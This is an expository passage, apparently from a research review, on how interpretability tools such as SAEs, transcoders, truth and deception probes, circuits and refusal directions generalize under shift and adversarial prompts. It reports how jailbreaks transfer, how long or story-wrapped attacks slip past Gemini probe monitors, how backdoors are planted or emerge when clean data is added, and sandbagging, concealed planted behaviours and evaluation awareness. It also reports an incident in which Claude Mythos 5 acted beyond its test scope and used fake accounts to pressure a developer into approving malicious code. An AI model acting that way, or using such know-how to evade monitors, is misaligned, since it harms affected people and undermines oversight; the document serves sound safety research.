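*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for SAE features that indicate whether a model can answer a question. Features that worked well on one dataset transferred unevenly to four others. Probes on the residual stream did better than SAE features on the dataset they were trained on, but their results on other datasets also varied widely. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and Rajamanoharan compared SAE probes with simpler ones under four difficult conditions, including a change in the inputs. SAE probes sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them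 to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features if their random starting points differ. A feature that appears in one SAE may therefore reflect the model, the dataset or chance. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to retrain the SAE from different starting points and on different datasets.

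### A mechanism that exists only in the transcoder

Unlike an SAE, which only has to represent activations, a transcoder stands in for a computation, and it can produce the right outputs by a different method from the model's. The informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example in which a transcoder imitates a model that replaces every number in a list with its absolute value. The transcoder can do this exactly with two features per number, one for positive values and one for negative values, and it learned these features when trained on random lists.

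Olah then repeated one list, three ones followed by zeros, in the training data. At a frequency of 5%, the transcoder learned a feature for this list. Training rewards a transcoder for using few active features, and one memorised feature can replace three ordinary features. The original model doesn't treat the list specially, so anyone who inferred its mechanism from the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the model had memorised the list.

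Both methods give the same output on the repeated list itself, but the error appears when the list changes slightly. Suppose the memorised feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2 and writes the result in all three places. For 1, 1, 1 it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. For 0.9, 1, 1 the feature alone gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, while the model gives 0.9, 1, 1.

This suggests comparing both the outputs and how they respond to small changes in each input. Olah added a penalty for differences in these responses, and the memorised feature disappeared, though some of the ordinary features were still slightly wrong. Olah presents these results as preliminary. They are evidence that a transcoder can learn a mechanism the original model doesn't use because of its training data, but they don't show how often this happens with real language models.

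Repeated data isn't the only possible cause. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied transcoders whose features can write to several later layers, the kind Anthropic used for its attribution graphs. In a toy model with a known mechanism, these transcoders turned a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations. The outputs still matched, so a test on the training distribution would not have detected the change.

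### Probes for truth

Studies of probes give the most direct measurements of how well fitted tools generalize, because researchers can train a probe on one dataset and test it on another. They usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

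In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, these probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On statements with "not", such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both.

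A probe that classifies every statement correctly on one dataset can get every statement wrong on another. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. Suppose an early layer represents the product t × p, which is 1 whenever the city is in the country named. Without "not", p is always 1, so the product equals t and a probe fitted to it classifies every statement correctly. With "not", the product is −t, so the same probe gets every statement wrong. No amount of data without "not" could show which of the two quantities the probe had learned. Lewontin's method has the same problem when each genotype lives in only one environment.

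Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the direction that doesn't reverse explained about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse explained more. Transfer was also harder when judging a statement took several steps of counting or arithmetic. Instructing the model to assess correctness changed the directions and could improve transfer between factual tasks.

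A probe can also seem to transfer between datasets because they share wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a classifier that uses only the words of a statement, without a language model. Any accuracy above that classifier's must come from something other than shared wording.

| Training statements | Test statements | Accuracy from wording alone | Accuracy of published probes (13B and 70B models) |
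|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two numbers is larger or smaller | Spanish words and their English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 and 0.97 |
| Which number is larger | Which number is smaller | 0.00 | 0.07 and 0.55 |

The transfer from numbers to translations is impressive because the topics have almost nothing in common and share no helpful wording. A probe trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse on the opposite kind, presumably because the pairs of numbers that make "larger" statements true make "smaller" statements false. The larger model's probe did far better than the floor but only slightly better than chance. Training on both kinds of comparison removes the shortcut of relying on which numbers are paired.

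Wording also matters within a topic. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that truth probes steadily lost accuracy as statements moved away from the wording in the training data, even on questions the model could answer. The probabilities the model gave when asked directly whether a statement was true were even more sensitive to these changes. On medical questions, however, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that switching between registers, such as formal and informal language, left the truth direction largely intact. Moving to another collection of questions did much more damage, even when both collections came from exams.

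### When truth probes transfer

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of statements in Llama-3.3-70B, covering five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on one type all had an AUROC above 0.95 on that type, and they worked well on the others.

Probes trained on the five types failed on two other kinds of lying, scoring about 0.55. In one, sycophantic lying, the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violated what the user expected. A probe trained on the pretend-dishonest data scored about 0.28 on the five types, well below chance. But a single probe trained on all the datasets performed well on all of them.

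This result resolves part of a dispute about whether models have one truth direction or many. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes from different tasks mostly pointed in very different directions and transferred only when their directions were similar. The paper concluded that models have no universal truth direction, but Ying and colleagues' joint probe shows that a shared direction can exist even when a probe trained on one dataset doesn't find it.

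They also found a better way to compare two probes with directions w_A and w_B:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Σ is the covariance of the test data, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. This similarity predicted transfer between datasets with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary angle between the probes.

The formula shows that whether two probes agree depends on the data. Suppose the probes are w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1), and the two numbers in an activation are uncorrelated, with variances v₁ and v₂. The similarity is then (v₁ − v₂)/(v₁ + v₂). For these same two probes, it is 0.98 when v₁ is 99 and v₂ is 1, so they give nearly the same ranking. It is 0 when the variances are equal, and −0.98 when v₁ is 1 and v₂ is 99.

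The measure is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because calculating w_B requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and anyone who has those can test the first probe on them directly. The joint probe's good results are on new examples of the types of lie it was trained on, so they don't show that it would detect other types.

Further training of the model can also change how well a probe transfers. Probes trained on the four truth types other than ethics scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70B model, which had not yet been trained for chat, and 0.62 in the chat version.

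### Probes for deception

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes on one source of deceptive and honest responses and tested them on three other scenarios. In two of them a model conceals insider trading, and in the third it deliberately does badly on a test, which is known as sandbagging. These are the AUROC scores:

| Scenario | Probe trained on the source data | Probe trained on the scenario itself |
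|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, when asked to confirm | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, in a report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The probes in the last column used only 100 principal components of the activations, so those components contained enough information to detect deception in every scenario. The original probe did worse because it learned a direction that separated deceptive from honest responses mainly in its own training data.

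A probe that transfers perfectly between subjects may still depend on the format of its training data. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about geography, science or history in a small Qwen model and tested each on the other two subjects. All six scores were 1.000. But the lies on every subject came from the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise it. The result is good evidence that the subject doesn't matter when the format stays the same. Finding out whether the probes detect lying would require testing them on lies in another format.

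Another approach is to use different probes for different kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tried this on ten datasets with Gemma-2-9B-IT. On a dataset where models under pressure contradict facts they know, a probe designed for dishonesty under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. Using the best probe for each dataset raised the average score by 0.108, to 0.797. However, the researchers picked these probes after seeing the results. Someone monitoring a model for deception would have to choose a probe before knowing what kind of deception to expect.

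## Worst-case inputs and adversarial prompts

Someone who wants to get past a deception probe can choose their prompts after the developer has chosen the probe. Let L(x) be the error of a probe or circuit on prompt x, and let D(x) be how often that prompt occurs. The average error is

E[L] = Σ D(x) × L(x)

A researcher who publishes the average of L(x) has measured it on one input distribution D, but an adversary can choose another. By sending the worst prompt every time, the adversary makes the average equal to the largest value of L(x).

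An average error limits how common large errors are, but it barely limits how large they can get. If errors are never negative and average 0.1, at most one prompt in 100 can have an error of 10 or more, but an adversary needs to find only one such prompt. Geneticists rarely have this problem with heritability estimates, because no one deliberately changes a population's environment to make the estimates wrong.

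In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out that optimisation, like a human adversary, can find and exploit rare failures. In an example they acknowledge is speculative, researchers edit a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training. The model being trained might then learn to produce outputs on which the edit fails.

### Three circuits on their worst inputs

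To see how badly circuits can fail, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three from earlier studies. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit and the greater-than circuit are both in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The voyage lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The third, the docstring circuit, is in a four-layer attention-only model and predicts which parameter of a Python function the function's documentation should describe next.

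They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's:

KL = Σ M(t) × ln(M(t)/C(t))

The sum is over all tokens t, and M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit assign to t. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the model assigns one token a probability of 100%, the divergence is about 0.1 when the circuit assigns that token 90%, 2.3 when it assigns 10%, and 6.9 when it assigns 0.1%.

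For each task, they drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 counterfactual prompts and tested every combination, a million pairs. In each pair, everything outside the circuit took its values from the counterfactual prompt.

This pairing was freer than in the original work. The original IOI counterfactuals changed the names but kept the same place and object, whereas here the place and object could change too. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a million pairs matched in the original way:

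| Task | Pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The mean error of 5.15 for IOI falls to 0.59 with the original pairing, so it is not the circuit's usual error. Most of it comes from mixing in information about a different place and object. The researchers defend the freer pairing by arguing that the published explanation of the circuit doesn't mention places or objects, so changing them shouldn't matter. This makes the freer pairing a fair test of the claim that the circuit contains everything relevant to the task. But it can also insert misleading signals, which Li and Janson call spoofing, so some of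 the error may come from the test itself.

The original pairing still leaves some very bad cases. The maximum for IOI is 15 times the mean, compared with less than three times under free pairing, so the original pairing's average is more reassuring but a poorer guide to the worst case. In all ten of the worst cases the paper lists for this pairing, the model predicted the right name and the circuit repeated the subject's name. For example, in a prompt where Rachel gave a kiss to somebody, the model predicted "Brandon" and the circuit predicted "Rachel".

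The prompts used only eight objects, and the largest errors under free pairing tended to involve the romantic ones, a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. They didn't trace these components, and romance can't explain every large error, because four of the ten worst pairs, including the worst, involved a basketball. In all ten, the ordinary prompt had a typically female and a typically male name, while the counterfactual had only typically male names, so gender may be part of the explanation.

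Counterfactuals can also cause failures by themselves. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs used the same counterfactual prompt, which had a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction was "file", although that word wasn't in the ordinary prompt.

The greater-than circuit did much better, matching the model's top prediction even in its ten worst cases under free pairing. Its largest errors are also easy to explain. A prompt about 1694 leaves only a few later years in the century, but replacement values from a prompt about 1601 are compatible with almost any year. A researcher who knows this can predict which prompts will cause large errors, which isn't yet possible for IOI.

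### How many prompts a bound requires

No sample can guarantee that it contains the worst prompt, but it can give an upper bound on a percentile of the error. To bound the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01, a researcher sorts the errors in a sample and takes the value 96% of the way up. This value is too low only if at least 96% of the sample happened to come from the lowest 95% of the distribution. The probability that the bound holds is therefore

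Pr(Y ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1)

Here p is 0.95, ε is the margin of 0.01, n is the number of inputs, and Y, the number of those inputs that come from the lowest 95%, follows a binomial distribution. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,282 inputs are enough for 95% confidence. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 takes 31,236 inputs. These sample sizes are the same for any model, task or measure of error.

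The inputs have to be independent, but the million pairs weren't, because each prompt appeared in 1,000 of them. Treating them as only 1,000 independent samples gives about 92% confidence for the 95th percentile.

More seriously, the bound holds only for new inputs from the same distribution. It also puts no limit on the errors in the worst 5%, which is where an adversary would look. If a trigger like the one in the earlier example occurs in one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 30,000 prompts, and a trigger that never occurs in the distribution won't appear in a sample of any size.

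### What high scores leave out

Researchers can also look for neglected inputs by separating the prompts a model gets right from those it gets wrong, as *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) does for several tasks. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts, so a circuit could reproduce none of these errors and still agree with the model on more than 99% of prompts.

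The circuits missed most of the model's errors. Under mean ablation, four IOI circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. This circuit is worst at explaining the prompts that cause mistakes, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

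Rarity only partly explains why circuits reproduce a model's wrong answers less reliably than its right ones. Zhang and colleagues looked for circuits in a Gemma 2 model answering science questions, and the model got 38% of their prompts wrong. A circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the right answers but only 54.4% of the wrong ones. The model also tends to prefer its wrong answers by a small margin, so a small change can reverse them. Comparing them with right answers that had equally small margins narrowed several of the gaps on science questions, but gaps remained for all the indirect object identification (IOI) circuits.

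They then searched for components missing from the manual IOI circuit. Adding 63 combinations of an attention head and a token position raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with a similar structure reached at most 41.3%.

The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. When the researchers made the added heads carry information about a snack instead of the object in the prompt, the larger circuit gave the right name in 107 of these cases. In 68 of them, the correction depended on the S-Inhibition heads, which steer the model away from the repeated name. This supports the suspicion that the published circuit omits an influence of the object, but it doesn't show what about an object matters.

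The last part of a model's behaviour can involve far more of the network than the rest. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued the training of GPT-2 small in two ways. One version had ordinary training, while the other also learned to cope with small adversarial changes to its token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the start of the network. These are the numbers of edges an IOI circuit needed to reach each level of faithfulness:

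| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Adversarial training may therefore make a nearly complete circuit easier to find. But these scores are averages over 200 standard prompts, so they don't show that the smaller circuit would do better on the worst ones. The training also made the model noticeably worse at the greater-than task.

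### Prompts that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues used their understanding of the IOI circuit to design difficult prompts. If GPT-2 small finds the right name by discarding the one that occurs twice, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. They added a sentence that mentions the indirect object again, such as one saying that Mary had a good day. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23% of prompts, compared with 0.7% before. When the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, though Wang and colleagues admit that people could have found such prompts without understanding the circuit.

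Nainani and colleagues tested the isolated circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's:

| Occurrences of the indirect object | Logit difference of the model | Logit difference of the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the model on the harder prompts. This is a flaw, because a circuit is supposed to reproduce the model's difficulties as well as its successes. Someone who relied on the isolated circuit would miss the model's weakness on these prompts. The verbal description of the mechanism, by contrast, underestimates the model. If the model discarded every repeated name, as the description implies, it would have no name left to output, yet it still favours the right one.

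The isolated circuit has an advantage because the researchers' choice of paths determines which name it discards. In the original prompts, only the subject occurs twice, so the circuit includes a path to the Duplicate Token heads from the subject's second occurrence, and the test replaces their input from other positions with averages. When the indirect object also occurs twice, information about its repetition never reaches these heads, and the circuit steers away from the subject every time. In the full model, one of the S-Inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

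Nainani and colleagues then looked for new circuits on the harder prompts. Both new circuits used all 26 heads and 110 edges of the original, plus 10 more edges when the indirect object occurred twice and 20 more when it occurred three times. The extra edges carry information about the indirect object's repetition to the heads that detect repeated names. The researchers conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, because the model reuses the same heads.

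This conclusion is reasonable for the heads, most of which seem to do the same job on the new prompts. It doesn't apply to the original list of edges or its faithfulness score, which were accurate only for prompts with one repeated name. The new circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.77 and 0.78, and it isn't fully clear how the model chooses between two repeated names. One early head that mostly attends to whichever name came first appears to influence the choice.

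### Refusal directions

Jailbreaks are the adversarial prompts that matter most for deployed models. Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that refusal depends on a single direction in the residual stream. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) recounts that suppressing this direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, and amplifying it made models refuse harmless ones. But such a direction, like a probe, depends on the prompts researchers used to find it.

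The single direction reported in 2024 is a real cause of refusal, but later studies found others. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searched Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models and found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction influences refusal. It also found directions that influence refusal independently of one another. Perpendicular directions are not always independent, because intervening on one can change the other in later layers.

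Joad and colleagues tested whether a direction estimated from one kind of prompt also applies to others. They used 11 categories of prompts, including hate speech, requests for help with crime, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests for things the model can't do. The directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular.

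Amplifying almost any of these directions made the models refuse most prompts of every kind, including harmless ones. Suppressing them gave a different result. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that a model no longer refused:

| Model | Directions from a single category | Direction from all 11 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0–14% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14–39% | 70% |
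| Qwen-7B | 1–74% | 87% |

Many directions are sufficient to cause refusal, but most of those from a single category are not necessary for refusal on other prompts. The result for the mixed direction suggests that the categories share a common core. This result is weaker evidence about prompts outside the 11 categories, and all three models are small by current standards.

The directions differ more in how they make a model refuse. Joad and colleagues found that some produced moral objections and others produced confusion or statements about being an AI. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) measured a similar effect in Gemma-2-9B. Amplifying one direction raised the number of words about content safety from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens when the model answered questions about itself. Random directions gave 1.13 to 2.16.

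Models also seem to represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. *HARC* (2026) found this separation in some layers but not others, and reports that different types of jailbreak affect the two signals differently. A monitor that uses only one signal could therefore work on the jailbreaks in its test set but miss another type, which is a concrete reason for Joshi and colleagues' warning about new jailbreaks.

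The worst prompts also vary between models, even when developers train them on the same data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 models with a billion parameters each. They sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how often it failed to refuse. They then correlated these rates between pairs of models:

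| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, followed by separate safety training | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

The choice of data mattered more for how often models failed to refuse. It accounted for 49% of the variance in their overall rates, though the uncertainty was large (12 to 70%). This share depends on which models the researchers compared, and these were trained on 25 particular datasets.

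The most effective adversarial prompts, as a group, transferred fairly well between models. The top tenth of prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another training run on the same data. The single most effective prompt was much less consistent across models. When Chang and colleagues ranked 91 jailbreak templates by how well they worked, the top template was the same in 67% of model pairs from one pretraining run but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data.

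The automated judge used to label the responses often labelled refusals as compliance. But the researchers' own labels for four of the models also showed that models from the same run were more alike. It isn't known whether the gap is as large in frontier models, which are far bigger. If it is, a developer who retrains a model on the same data will need to search for its worst prompts again.

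## Shift between testing and deployment

Inputs in deployment differ from test prompts even when nobody is trying to cause a failure. Four kinds of shift are common:

- Topics and languages change. A developer may set a monitor's threshold on general conversation, and users may then ask about programming.
- Contexts get longer. A probe that learned from short prompts may have to find one harmful request in a million tokens of code.
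- Agents read the output of tools. A model that works by running commands meets error messages, web pages and security warnings, which a list of questions doesn't contain.
- The model helps to produce its own inputs. Late in a long conversation, most of the context may be the model's earlier replies and other people's reactions to them.

Developers can prepare for new topics, long contexts and tool outputs by collecting examples of them. This works less well for inputs the model helps to produce, because those inputs depend on which model is running.

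### When the model helps to produce its inputs

A model's outputs affect what it reads next, much as genes can affect which environment a person ends up in (gene-environment covariance). The probability of a whole session is

P(session) = Π E(xₜ | history) × M(yₜ | history)

In a test made of single prompts, the inputs depend only on the users and tools. In a longer session, they also depend on the model, because its replies affect what the users and tools send next. Two models with the same users and tools can therefore have different input distributions.

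Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of looking for a way around a restriction, and then reads pages it would otherwise never see. About 63% of 100-step sessions will include such pages. If retraining lowers the chance to 0.1% per step, about 10% will. So nobody can specify the deployment distribution before choosing the model, and retraining the model to correct a fault changes the distribution again.

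In an extreme case of this shift, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The model's own actions took it beyond the simulated network into situations the testers hadn't designed.

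Researchers can break this dependence by giving one model a transcript that another model wrote, but this creates a new kind of input. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares such "off-policy" transcripts of real coding sessions with real sessions that the model produced itself. Probes for whether the model recognises a test gave the off-policy transcripts higher scores, but when asked directly how likely each transcript was to be a test, the model gave them lower scores. The two sets of sessions may differ in other ways too, but the result is a reason not to assume that replaying transcripts gives the same measurements as live use.

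### Probes for live use in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed public account of shift in a working monitor. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is hard because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on long ones made by adding whole code repositories before or after a short request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

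The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a short request in a long input barely changes the result. If 100 tokens score 10 each and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is still about −1. The rare trigger in the earlier example disappeared for the same reason, though that average was over prompts rather than tokens.

Taking the highest-scoring token instead prevents dilution, but it gives a long prompt many more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores too high, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of setting off the monitor. The measured error rates show both problems:

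| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
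| Attention probe, best window of 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Two changes fixed the failure on long prompts. The first was averaging within a sliding window of 10 tokens and using the highest average, which required no long training data. The second was training on long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive. A new design can therefore replace some training data, provided its designers know which shift to expect and why it causes errors.

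Neither change helped much with attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become harmful over several messages, also remained difficult, even though the training data included some. Kramár and colleagues got a lower overall error by using the probe for clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the uncertainty was wide. They acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Google has nevertheless deployed probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini.

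The ranking of the probes depends on how much each kind of error counts. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks. By that measure, the averaging linear probe had an error of 6.2%, and a linear probe that used the highest moving average had an error of 8.6%. But the averaging probe missed 99.1% of long attacks, while the moving-average probe missed 1.7%. The weights are sensible for a service with very few attackers, but a company with different users could reasonably prefer the moving-average probe.

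The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are in the traffic. The window probe catches 97% of long attacks and flags 1.2% of harmless long prompts. At those rates, about 44% of its alarms are real if one long prompt in 100 is an attack, but fewer than 1% are real if one in 10,000 is.

### Hidden triggers

Behaviour that appears only on rare inputs is a more serious problem for testing. To study it, researchers train models to behave normally until a certain phrase, name or situation appears. This hidden rule is called a backdoor. Because researchers planted the backdoor themselves, they know what a tool should find and can check whether it does.

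*AuditBench* (2026) uses models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or excessive deference to users, many of which the models have also been trained not to confess. An auditing agent tries to identify the behaviour using one tool at a time. Black-box tools, which use only prompts and replies, were the most successful. Five white-box tools, which read the model's activations, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents and learned to hide it by imitating examples. They made little difference on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations.

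The training method made a bigger difference than these gains. Average success across all tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the developers had planted and concealed the behaviour. A detection rate therefore depends on which models were tested as well as which prompts were used.

Planted behaviours aren't always reliable, either. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before testing a detection method. Only seven showed their documented behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts and much more often than an ordinary model did. The method worked on all seven. The screening made the experiment cleaner, but it also removed the models whose behaviour was weak or inconsistent, as unplanned behaviour may well be.

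Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether success on planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that were not planted. They searched replies to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find its cause. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one reply out of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

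They then gave another model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also use one of three tools that read activations:

- sparse autoencoders;
- activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

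All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests on planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here. This held for predictors from three companies, and after an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Narrow training on a planted behaviour often leaves unusual content in the activations that has no source in the prompt. If a model has a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but absent from the prompt. But the cause of the naming error was in the prompt, among hundreds of other details, and its presence was not unusual. To identify the cause, a tool would have to reveal the link between the names and the error. The natural-language autoencoder's output included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

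This is good evidence against assuming that results on planted triggers will carry over, but not against interpretability in general. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment they had to predict. This ruled out patching, the main method in circuit research. The study also covered only behaviour whose cause a simple edit could reveal.

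### Triggers that appear when clean data is added

Developers sometimes test suspicious training data by training a small model on it alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that this test can miss a backdoor. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The replies contained only numbers, so the training data contained no German. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists for other users, written without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it mentioned another name or no name.

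Longer training doesn't explain this, because training for as many steps on the original 5,000 lists still produced no German. The effect also appeared in other settings:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Poisoned data only | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete names of birds | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
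| Cheating on tasks, under a prompt that asks for it | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Images of digits with a white patch and the wrong label | Classifies other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model in which the strength of the behaviour is a × task + b × trigger. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael), so these examples determine only the sum a + b, and training on them tends to put the weight on a. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour, so adding them pushes a towards 0 and b has to account for the behaviour. An ordinary question that mentions Michael measures b, because it contains the trigger without the task.

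The truth probes trained only on statements without "not" had the same problem. Here, though, separating the two causes creates the backdoor, so the effect of a training example depends on the rest of the training data. This dependence isn't universal, since Gemma-3-4b-it could learn the German behaviour from a large enough set of poisoned lists alone.

The cheating experiment is the most worrying for deployment. Under a normal assistant prompt, the model gave misaligned answers at close to the same rate as the untrained model. A developer who tested it only under that prompt would have found nothing wrong.

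### Models that recognise tests

Being tested can itself trigger a change in a model's behaviour. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which it may mention in its reasoning or show only in its activations. Researchers often use a probe to look for signs of it in the activations. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), the probe's direction is the average activation on test prompts minus the average on deployment prompts. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that even a simple probe generalised well, and concluded that models may easily recognise current deception tests as artificial.

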